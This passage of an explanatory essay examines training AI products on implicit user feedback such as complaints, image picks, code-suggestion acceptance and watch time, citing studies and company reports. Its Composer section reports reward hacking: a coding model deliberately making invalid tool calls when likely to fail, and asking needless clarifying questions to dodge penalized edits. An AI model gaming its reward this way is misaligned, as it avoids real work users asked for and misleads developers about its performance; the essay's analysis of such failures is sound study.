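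Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for the equivalent in conversations with chatbots. One of the three read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback across 77 of them. Users rephrased their request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, corrected the model in 18, said it was wrong without explaining why in 13, and expressed approval in only 9.

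The team then had a language model search for such messages. It flagged 134 passages, fewer than half of which (58) matched the human reader's, and it missed 43 that the reader had marked. Many of these errors were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether they could build one on their own computer. The language model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader labeled it a new question.

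The method produced about 174,000 examples from a million conversations, with roughly 15 negative examples for each positive one. Most answers could still have been good, because users have more to gain from complaining, which can get them a better answer, than from saying thanks. If 80% of answers satisfy users, 30% of dissatisfied users complain and 0.5% of satisfied users say thanks, complaints will outnumber thanks by 15 to 1. Follow-up messages therefore also need a correction for propensity, with separate propensities for praise and complaints.

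Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 of the positive examples, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had no training in conversation, so almost any set of decent chat answers might have helped. Two automatic judges were also much less favorable to the smaller trained models, and one preferred them to the originals in only 31% and 38% of cases.

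*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used logs from two collections of conversations to test whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint, such as a request for clarification, than from the mere fact that the user was unhappy. The paper reports that the content helped on the short, human-written questions in a benchmark called MT-Bench, but not on the longer and more complex ones in WildBench. Its full title describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

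Later work has mostly tried to clean up the signal, and the corrections and filters described earlier made a large difference for both Peng's team and Jin's team. The 2025 result is therefore a reason to be selective about which messages to train on rather than ignore them all.

Edits are more specific than complaints because the user supplies the better version. But people tend to edit drafts that are worth saving and throw away the hopeless ones, so a dataset made only of edits will contain few of the model's worst failures. A developer can reduce this bias by also recording discarded drafts.

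Unedited text is ambiguous in the same way as an unclicked search result. Someone who fixes two sentences in the first paragraph of a long report may have approved of the last page or never reached it. If one user in four reads the last page, a developer could give each edit there a weight of four, to make up for the edits the other three would have made if they had read it. The developer would first need to find out how far people read.

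### Collecting better data in the first place

Developers can also change what users see so that the log needs less correction. An image generator can place its four images in random order without making the product worse, since users don't expect the best one first. Random order does make search results worse, so the 2016 experiment moved only the top result, and only for a week, then used the data to correct ordinary clicks.

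Interleaving is a way to compare two versions of a product fairly. Joachims used it in 2002 to compare his search engine with Google. He merged the two rankings into one list so that users saw almost the same number of top links from each, however far down they read. The page didn't show which ranking a link came from. If users clicked more links from one ranking over many queries, he could infer that they preferred it. An image generator could do this by filling each grid with two images from the old model and two from the new one, in random order. If users liked the two models equally, the new one would get half of the picks.

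Interleaving removes the advantage of position, but a striking thumbnail or a misleading title can still influence what users pick. It also shows only which of two versions users prefer, and both could be poor.

A chat assistant can occasionally get an explicit judgment from the person who wrote the prompt by showing two answers and asking which is better. The developer should choose the prompts at random, because users who volunteer to compare answers may have unusual tastes. Some users will still skip the question or click carelessly to get rid of it, so the questions have to be rare.

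Surveys can supply the propensity that the log lacks. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 random users whether a conversational reply helped, and 800 say yes. If 40 of those 800 copied the reply, the propensity to copy a helpful reply is 5%. The survey measures satisfaction more precisely than corrected copying data from 1,000 replies would, with a typical error of about 1 point compared with 12, but the developer can use the 5% to estimate satisfaction across millions of replies that the survey didn't cover. Even if the true figure is 6%, the error changes the estimates for two versions of the model in the same proportion, so the better version still gets the higher estimate, as long as people are equally likely to copy a helpful reply from either one.

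A few survey answers would also help ImplicitRM by showing which of its two estimates represents preference. But surveys have their own selection bias. If annoyed users are more likely to respond, the developer will underestimate satisfaction. People who have stopped using the product may never see the survey.

### Errors that reweighting can't remove

Weighting the choices cannot reveal how users would judge outputs they never saw, and the same limit applies to old logs from an earlier version of a model. The developer has to show some users these outputs first, even though many will be worse than the usual ones.

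Causes that the log doesn't record are harder to notice. For example, people at work may copy more answers than people at home and may also be harder to please. If the log doesn't record where people are, using a single propensity for both groups will make the answers that workers receive look better than they are. Collecting more data in the same way won't fix this error, and it will make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

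Users also click or copy some things without approving of them. Joachims and his coauthors prove that accidental clicks don't change which ranking is best if users are equally likely to click any irrelevant result by mistake. Misleading titles break this condition because they attract more mistaken clicks than honest ones. Dubious answers break it too when people copy them to check elsewhere. Inverse propensity weighting then gives those copies the same extra weight as real approvals.

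Training can also make an old correction wrong. Suppose a new version formats its conversational replies so that 6% of satisfied users copy them instead of 5%. If satisfaction stays at 80% and the developer keeps dividing by the old propensity of 5%, estimated satisfaction rises to 96%. A model trained on this reward could learn to produce text that is easy to copy, so the developer has to measure the propensity again after each major update.

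Even perfect weights recover only what users approved of at the time, including wrong answers they couldn't check. Adding other rewards, as Meta did when it trained on hearts, may limit the harm, but it doesn't make users' judgments more accurate.

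## Does a pick show what the user wanted?

Jim Fan claimed that upscales are "exactly aligned" with what users want. In 2023 several research groups collected users' picks from image generators and measured how well others could predict them, which tests the claim indirectly. A choice that strangers can predict reflects something people can see in the images. If strangers can't predict it, the user may have had private reasons or chosen almost at random, and a developer would want to know which.

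### Guessing a stranger's pick

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used data from a Discord server where people generated images with a Stable Diffusion bot. A user typed a prompt, and the bot returned several images, usually four. If the user liked one, they sent it back with the same prompt, and the bot returned refined versions. These messages followed a fixed format, so a simple program could find them and record which image the user had sent back. Seven weeks of messages gave 25,205 choices by 2,659 users.

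The researchers set aside 5,000 of these choices and tested how often different guessers could identify the chosen image. One was CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Another was a version of CLIP that they trained further on about 20,000 of the other choices.

| Guesser | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Chance | 26.1% |
| A model that rates beauty without seeing the prompt | 31.4% |
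| CLIP (two versions) | 32.9% and 33.1% |
| Other people | 42.0% |
| CLIP trained on users' choices | 43.5% |

People did much better than chance but were still wrong more than half the time. Differences in taste could explain this, but so could noise alone. Take the four lighthouses from earlier, with utilities of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Under Luce's formula, two people with identical tastes who each make their own noisy pick will choose the same image only 37% of the time. A user who had forgotten the grid and saw it again would repeat their first pick just as rarely. So the 42% could come from users who share one taste and choose carelessly, or from users who each know exactly what they want but want different things.

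If most of the disagreement is noise, a single pick is weak evidence, but the errors largely cancel over many picks, and labelers could provide much the same information. If most of it comes from users' private tastes and purposes, each pick contains information that labelers can't supply, though a reward model that averages over all users will lose most of it.

The same arithmetic helps explain how a classifier could do slightly better than people. Someone who always named the best lighthouse would be right 53% of the time, compared with 37% for someone who made their own noisy pick. A model trained on thousands of choices learns what is popular, without the random variation in one person's picks. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of people's preferences. They don't report how many people made the guesses, so the classifier's 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that it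 does better than people.

Even a weak signal can be useful for training. The researchers used the classifier to sort generated images into good and bad, and put the words "Weird image." before the prompts of the bad ones. They trained Stable Diffusion on both kinds, then steered it away from whatever it had learned to associate with that phrase. Five people compared its images with the original model's on 100 prompts, and the trained model won the vote on 72. Some of that gain may have come from about 200,000 real images in the training data, which another model had selected for their beauty. The judges also had to guess what each prompt's author had wanted.

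### Predicting whether anyone upscales

A user's decision to upscale nothing might show that the whole grid was poor, which a pick can't show. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied that decision on Midjourney in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*. Between 23 January and 1 March 2023, they collected prompts from one of its Discord channels for newcomers, and they kept 169,620 after cleaning. Users had upscaled an image for 25% of these prompts. Midjourney version 5 had not come out, so upscaling still used GPU time.

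The researchers trained two small models to predict whether a user had upscaled any image, one from the grid of images and the other from the prompt alone. They tested both on equal numbers of upscaled and non-upscaled prompts, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The image model was right 55.6% of the time and the prompt model 58.2%. Larger models might do better, since the researchers wanted only to show that some difference existed and didn't look for the best settings.

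Oddly, the prompt predicted upscales at least as well as the pictures did. Prompts that led to an upscale were longer, averaging 16.7 words compared with 14.8. They also contained more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description but are thought to improve the result. Such prompts may produce better images, but the people who write them may also be more committed users who upscale more often whatever they get. The study didn't control for who wrote the prompt, so it can't separate the two explanations.

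Don-Yehiya and colleagues also grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each one user's series of attempts at one image. On average, a thread contained 0.4 prompts that led to an upscale, so at least 60% of threads contained none. Some of those users had probably given up, but others may have been satisfied with the small version in the grid or only trying out the service. A developer who treats all of these threads as failures will be wrong about some of them.

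Upscales can mislead too. The researchers note that people sometimes upscale an image because it is so bad that it is funny, or to document how they arrived at the final picture. They expected such cases to have little effect overall, which seems reasonable, but they didn't count them. A joke upscale is an especially bad training label because it rewards the kind of failure the developer wants to remove.

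### Users learn the model's habits

The Midjourney study mainly found that, in the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts tended to grow longer and to contain more magic words and more repeated words. They also became easier for a language model to predict. Short prompts got longer and long ones got shorter, until both were about the same length.

Some of this is users adding details they had left out. If someone who wants a lighthouse in a storm asks only for a lighthouse and gets a sunny one, they will add the storm. But "8K" and repeated words don't describe anything in the scene. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore think that users were also adapting to the kind of language Midjourney handled well, possibly without noticing.

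This creates a problem for anyone who trains on the picks. Suppose a user starts with "a lighthouse in a storm", gets dull pictures, and changes the prompt to "a lighthouse in a storm, highly detailed, 8K" before getting one worth upscaling. The log pairs that picture with the second prompt. A model trained on many such pairs sees many prompts in the style that already worked and few written the way people write before they learn that style. Newcomers then have to learn the same tricks, and their picks go into the next log. The researchers warned of this but left testing the effects of such training to later work.

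Developers could reduce the problem by pairing the final pick with the first prompt in the thread. That would teach the model what people mean when they write naturally, but the pairing would be wrong whenever the user changed their mind after the first prompt.

### Asking the person who wrote the prompt

Picks from Discord are implicit feedback. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected explicit feedback from people making their own images. Its web application showed users two images for their prompt and asked them to pick the one they preferred or declare a tie. It then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The researchers found users through social media, got their consent to publish the data, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast.

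They had also tried showing four images without ties, which is close to Midjourney's grid, and two images without ties. Two images with ties produced the most user engagement and the most agreement between raters. The grid Fan had in mind may therefore be a fairly poor way to measure preferences, although it suits someone who wants a picture quickly.

By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made nearly 969,000 judgments. The researchers trained a reward model called PickScore on about 584,000 of them and tested it on 500 prompts from 500 different users. A prediction earned one point if it was correct and half a point if either the user or the predictor, but not both, declared a tie, which is why random guessing scores above 50%.

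| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8% |
| CLIP | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 66.7% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but the experts it was compared with were their own friends and colleagues, who knew nothing about what the user wanted beyond the prompt. The researchers acknowledge this and take it as a reason to collect judgments from real users. The experts' low score fits the argument that outsiders lack information about what users want, but it also fits noisy choices. With 500 test prompts, each accuracy has a typical error of about 2 points, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the experts is uncertain.

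PickScore was more useful for comparing models than for predicting single choices. The researchers used about 14,000 user judgments to rank 45 image generators, most of which were the same few models with different settings. PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.67 for Wu's model and 0.31 for CLIP. We would expect this if much of the error in single picks is random. Suppose users prefer the better of two versions only 55% of the time. One pick is very weak evidence of which version is better, but the share measured from 1,000 independent picks has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to identify the better version with some confidence.

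But averaging can't remove a bias that most users share. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more beautiful images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of what the prompt asked for. Wu and colleagues saw the same tendency in their model, and a similar one had appeared in users' choices between MusicLM clips.

### What later work changed

Better technology has so far made picks only slightly easier to predict than in the 2023 measurements, which used weak image generators and small reward models. HPSv3, the 2025 reward model trained partly on Midjourney users' picks, builds on a model with seven billion parameters and uses about 1.5 million pairs. It scored 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, 2.3 points more than PickScore, a gain close to the test's margin of error.

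Ma and colleagues also compared versions of their model trained separately on three older collections: Pick-a-Pic, which contains users' picks, and ImageReward and HPDv2, which contain labelers' judgments.

| Training data | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic (users) | Accuracy on ImageReward (labelers) | Accuracy on HPDv2 (labelers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 61.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageReward | 64.4% | 65.5% | 80.5% |
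| HPDv2 | 64.4% | 62.6% | 82.3% |

The model trained on users' judgments predicted other users' picks about 6 points better than the models trained on labelers' judgments did. Picks therefore contain a pattern that models didn't learn from the labelers' data, which is some of the best evidence for learning from users. But the collections also differ in their prompts and image generators, and each model was the best of the three at predicting its own collection. Some of the 6 points may come from those differences rather than from who was judging.

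HPSv3 offers limited evidence about Midjourney users' picks. The picks supplied 150,000 pairs, about 10% of the training data, and these could come from as few as 50,000 picks. Ma and colleagues call this data crucial, but they report no version trained without it and didn't test how well the model predicts such picks.

For most of the new pairs, they instead had 9 to 19 labelers judge each pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This removes careless judgments, but it also removes pairs on which people with different tastes disagree. A developer can't filter ordinary picks this way, because only one person chooses from each grid.

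The largest of these collections appears in a 2026 successor, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, which describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs from Arena. Arena is a public site where people vote between the outputs of different models. The votes cover more than 100 image generators and run from April 2025 to June 2026. Before training, the researchers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts.

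They still didn't rely on votes alone. Their preference reward captures quality and composition but doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. So they added one score for including requested content, another for leaving out unrequested content, and a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking. Researchers had noticed in 2023 that preference models sometimes favored an image's looks over how well it followed the prompt, and by 2026 at least one team was designing its training to address that weakness.

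*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited facial features by varying amounts and measured how reward models' scores changed. PickScore, HPSv3 and two other models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The study included CLIP, the starting point for many such models, as a control. The results suggest that the bias appears only when a model learns from people's preferences. Someone who asks for a tired fisherman may want him to look tired, but a generator trained on these scores would be rewarded for making him handsome.

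The 2023 picks are still in use. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for training fast image generators, used a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models of that period. A new generator can still learn from these pairs which of two old images people liked, but the pairs contain few examples of the new generator's own mistakes.

### One taste or many

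Combining everyone's picks into one reward can make a model strongly favor what a small majority prefers. Suppose 60% of users prefer a glossy lighthouse, 40% prefer a plain one, and everyone always picks the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the glossy version a reward 0.41 higher. If the starting model drew both equally often, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would draw the glossy one about 58 times as often as the plain one. The 40% who prefer the plain one would almost never see it, even though every pick accurately showed what the user wanted.

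Midjourney tried to address this with personalization. In 2024, users could compare pairs of images to build a profile of their taste, then apply it to their own prompts. The pseudonymous essayist gwern rated 5,445 pairs in about a week. He found that the feature helped him get away from Midjourney's usual look, which he described as colorful pictures with a single figure in the center, often a sexualized woman. But he thought he gained very little after roughly the first 400 ratings.

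His main complaint was about which images Midjourney asked him to compare. A photograph of a swimsuit model might appear next to an abstract painting. The images differed in so many ways that his choice couldn't show whether he disliked photographs, swimsuits or the composition. He wanted pairs that were as similar as possible except in style, and he wanted Midjourney to ask about cases where its prediction was uncertain.

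Information theory supports the second request. If a model already expects a user to choose one image with 95% probability, the choice provides 0.29 bits of information on average. If the model considers both images equally likely, the choice provides 1 bit. gwern guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons might do better than the 1,500 or more he had made, but he didn't test it.

He also distrusted some of his own ratings. After many comparisons, he had to make an effort not to choose the glossy, familiar image each time. He ignored the prompts too, because attractive images so often failed to follow them. Although he cared a great deal about the result, ratings like these could push a model toward the look he was trying to escape.

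Another user in the same discussion ranked around 2,000 images, most of which they considered bad, and found that the resulting profile still captured some of their main tastes. *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, gwern's summary of his criticism, calls the feature "inefficient, noisy, and crude" but still recommends it. Both accounts suggest that some personal taste is stable enough to learn from pairs. They are much weaker evidence than a blind test, though, because both come from enthusiasts who knew when the feature was on.

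*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested whether a user's own history helps predict which of two images they will prefer. Its reward model, which takes the individual user into account, was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which scores an image the same for everyone. Knowing the user added only 2 points, either because people's tastes in images are fairly similar and their judgments noisy, or because models are still bad at learning personal taste.

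*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) approaches the same problem with actual picks. It fits a separate reward for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most judgments and tests each reward on 50 held-out pairs. Even a reward fitted to one user can't detect what that user wanted from a particular image. A person's past picks may show that they like muted colors, but not that the lighthouse picture they requested today is for a child's bedroom.

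### What happened when researchers asked Twitter users

All of these studies use picks or ratings to predict other picks or ratings. An audit of Twitter (now X) instead compared a system built on users' behavior with what those users said they wanted. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.

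Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting how people would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. Researchers mixed the algorithm's choices with recent tweets in random order and asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices also contained more anger and more hostility toward the other political side.

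Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with tweets in chronological order, which would usually be taken to mean that they preferred the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulse predicts this pattern, but the audit can't show that impulse was the cause. The ranking may also have predicted engagement badly in some cases, or people may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights.

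Stated preferences had a problem too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about individual tweets at only one point in time.

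Image picks are probably better evidence of what users want than Twitter engagement is, because the user has asked for something specific. But the audit shows that a signal can pass a company's A/B tests and still not match what people say they want.

### When to trust a pick, and how to find out more

A pick is good evidence when the options are attempts at the same request, the service places them in random order, and the person choosing has a use for the result. Picks are most useful for comparing two versions of a model over many users, because much of the noise averages out. A pick is much weaker evidence that a particular image was good or followed the prompt. Most picks come from people who have already adapted to the product, so they provide little evidence of what newcomers want.

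A company could settle much of the remaining dispute by asking the same users again. It could take a random sample of grids, including ones with no pick, and, a few weeks later, show each user their prompt and their four images in a new order, without marking any earlier pick. The company would ask which image they would choose now, whether any of the four was what they had wanted, and what they had done with the picture. It would also have strangers choose from the same grids.

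If strangers matched the original pick 42% of the time and users repeated it 85% of the time, most picks would reflect stable tastes or purposes that strangers can't see. If users repeated it only 45% of the time, the picks would be mostly noise, and labelers could replace users with little loss. Users might also change their minds in a consistent direction, for example from the most striking image to the one that best matched the prompt. Their first picks would then contain a predictable error that the developer could estimate and correct for.

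People who remember their first pick may repeat it to be consistent, which would make picks look more reliable than they are. The company could check this by asking one group after two weeks and another after two months. A longer wait gives people more time to forget, but also more time for their needs to change, so asking what they did with the picture is as important as asking them to choose again. Someone who printed the lighthouse and hung it on the wall probably got what they wanted, even if they would choose a different picture today.

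## Does training on live use make products better?

Training on millions of user picks may improve a product even if single picks are noisy. A company can test this by training a model on users' actions and running an A/B test. Cursor, Meta and the Chinese video app Kuaishou have published figures on products they trained this way. Each company measured its own product, and no outside replication has turned up.

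### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and Cursor says it handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

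0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is +0.05 at p = 0.30, so the model does better by showing the suggestion, and −0.05 at p = 0.20, where showing nothing is better. A developer who prefers another threshold t can set the two rewards to 1 − t and −t. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, used a filter to limit unwanted suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, though Thakkar's finding doesn't establish this. A filter like this doesn't change the underlying model, so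 its suggestions get no better. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model, using the policy gradient theorem and producing a new version every two hours or less.

By Cursor's own figures, the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before, whatever the old rate was. For example, if they accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 38% of the 79 the new model makes in the same situations, which is still about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So programmers mostly benefit from fewer interruptions, and they don't seem to get more suggestions they want.

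A perfect filter could have done almost as well. Removing 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, would have raised the accept rate by 27%. Real filters make mistakes, so matching a perfect one is still a good result. But Jain doesn't say how many users the comparison covered or whether Cursor assigned them to the two models at random.

### Why an accepted suggestion may not be useful

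A suggestion can win acceptance and still waste the programmer's time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, define a suggestion's value as the time it saves. If Copilot shows one, the programmer spends time reading it, and then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code by hand. They show that, under certain assumptions, a tool should show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below

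(reading time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

Suppose a suggestion appears without a wait, takes 3 seconds to read, and replaces code that would take 20 seconds to write. If users accept it 30% of the time, its expected reward in Jain's simplified scheme is +0.05 regardless of how much editing it needs afterward, so the model shows it. If an accepted suggestion needs 5 seconds of editing, showing it saves time when the acceptance rate is above 3/15, or 20%, so at 30% it saves 1.5 seconds on average. If it needs 12 seconds of editing, the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, and showing it adds 0.6 seconds on average.

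Mozannar and colleagues couldn't apply their formula directly because they couldn't predict these times well from the logs. Their best estimate of reading time explained only 13% of the variation. So they built a filter that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, using logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who had seen about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. GitHub later put a minimal version of this filter into Copilot.

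In a test on past data, users had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The filter could hide 52.9% of all suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the accept rate to 45.6%, though they expect this figure is too high. Counting suggestions directly gives 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, the filter hides about 53, including 4.6 that users accepted, which leaves 17.9 accepted out of 47. The accept rate rises by more than two thirds, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much time the lost suggestions would have saved and how much the rejected ones wasted, which the accept rate doesn't measure.

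Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller study by the same group, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from about 62% to 84%. A programmer who is busy thinking may ignore a good suggestion, which the log will record as a rejection. Rejected suggestions can also help, for example by reminding someone of a function they had forgotten.

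Choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance also favors short fragments, because they are more likely to be right than complete answers. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used their acceptance model to predict which version users would be most likely to accept. When the context included the first lines of the solution, the model rated a version from the first fifth of the solution highest in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it rated a single token highest, which is often no longer than a word. With only the problem description as context, the model did not favor short versions in this way. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had actually shown, so some of the bias may come from patterns in what Copilot shows. Still, the result is a good reason for Cursor to include the size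 of a suggestion in its reward.

A developer could also include the user's reading time in the reward. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) does this for a tool that completes ordinary text. An accepted suggestion raises the reward according to how many characters it saves the user from typing, and every suggestion lowers it to account for the user glancing at it and reading it. With the paper's default penalties, a one-character completion is worth showing if the user has at least a 19% chance of accepting it, and a ten-character one if the chance is at least 9%.

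In simulations with an ideal user who never makes typos, Chitnis and colleagues found no evidence that reinforcement learning led to faster typing than a fixed confidence threshold. They also cite an earlier study in which suggestions could slow people down, but users often preferred having them because typing felt like less work. Time saved is therefore a better measure than acceptance, but it leaves out some of what people value in a tool.

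### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle for Composer that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model, then tests and releases the new version.

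Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and published three results:

| Measure | Change, by Cursor's own figures |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Edits that stay in the code are better evidence than accepted suggestions, because the programmer has had more time to find mistakes. But bad code can also stay because nobody has looked at it again. The effects on users' behavior are small. If users had complained after 10 of every 100 responses, a 3.13% fall would leave about 9.7. Some of the improvement could come from the shorter wait rather than from better code. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so we can't tell how much of the first two changes is due to chance.

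When Cursor trained its Composer model on live use, it originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer could therefore never receive a negative reward for such a call, so it learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

To see why this raised Composer's reward, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call has no penalty. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of what the model does on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

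In the other hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, which could be penalized because part of the reward depended on its edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize that share, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

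Both hacks let Composer score zero on tasks where its expected score was negative. Cursor Tab has the same option by design, since it earns zero for showing nothing. That works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs an answer, so zero is too high a score for avoiding the task.

Cursor's later reports contain little about how much live training contributes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions as the main method, with added rewards for coding style and communication. This training also produced odd behavior. The model began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal.

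In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credited the next model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor still describes the live method on its Composer product page, but no newer A/B figures for it have turned up. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was faster and much cheaper per task than some leading rivals on independent benchmarks. Those results reflect everything Cursor did to the model, including its choice of starting model, so they can't isolate the effect of users' feedback.

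### A video feed trained on watch time

Kuaishou directly compared live feedback with a reward model. Its short-video app and a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, together have 400 million daily users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes the model that recommends videos in these apps.

The live reward comes mostly from watch time. People spend longer on long videos, so the team compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than they watched 90% of videos of about that length, the video scores 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each batch get a reward of +1. Videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and the team ignores the rest in training.

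The team ran an A/B test of three versions of the new model, trained with a reward model, with live feedback, and with both. The table shows the change from Kuaishou's previous recommender, according to the company's own figures.

| Measure | Reward model | Live feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Time in app, Lite | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
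| Watch time, Kuaishou | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Watch time, Lite | +0.50% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards, Kuaishou | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Live feedback beat the reward model on time in the app, which the team considers the most important measure. But for someone who spends an hour a day on Kuaishou, the difference is about one second, and the team gives no margins of error. The reward model did far better on likes, comments and forwards. On Lite, it also did better on total watch time, even though the live reward was the one built from watch time.

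This doesn't show that either source of reward is better, because the two methods also rewarded different things. The reward model combined several goals, while the live reward used mainly watch time. All three versions also had a new architecture that the previous recommender lacked, and that architecture accounts for part of every gain in the table.

Another of the team's experiments gives clearer support for live training. They trained two versions of OneRec on users' reactions, one using only videos that an older system had recommended and the other also using videos that OneRec itself had recommended. Both versions used about the same amount of training data. On Kuaishou, comments fell by 5.0% and forwards by 2.2% with the first version. With the second, comments rose by 6.4% and forwards by 3.4%. Time in the app rose with both, but more with the second. Reactions to a model's own recommendations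 were apparently more useful than reactions to another system's, as we would expect from the theory of on-policy data.

Kuaishou then tested a larger version, trained only on live feedback, for a week. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Lite, but the company's measure of whether users keep coming back over seven days rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. A week is too short to show much about retention, but so far the gain is largest on the measure closest to the reward and close to zero on one that reflects whether people want to return.

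When all recommendations in a separate test group came from the new model, views of cold-start videos, which are generally new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Lite. A measure called cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9%, which probably means that recommendations became more alike. The team calls these trends concerning. The new architecture may be partly responsible, but a reward based on watch time does nothing to encourage showing new videos that might fail. If fewer people see new videos, the company also learns less about which ones people would like.

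### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta has published the most convincing experiment of the group. Its advertising tool suggests other ways to word an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use up to five versions, and Meta's system shows the ones that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the model behind this tool on Facebook users' clicks and called the result AdLlama.

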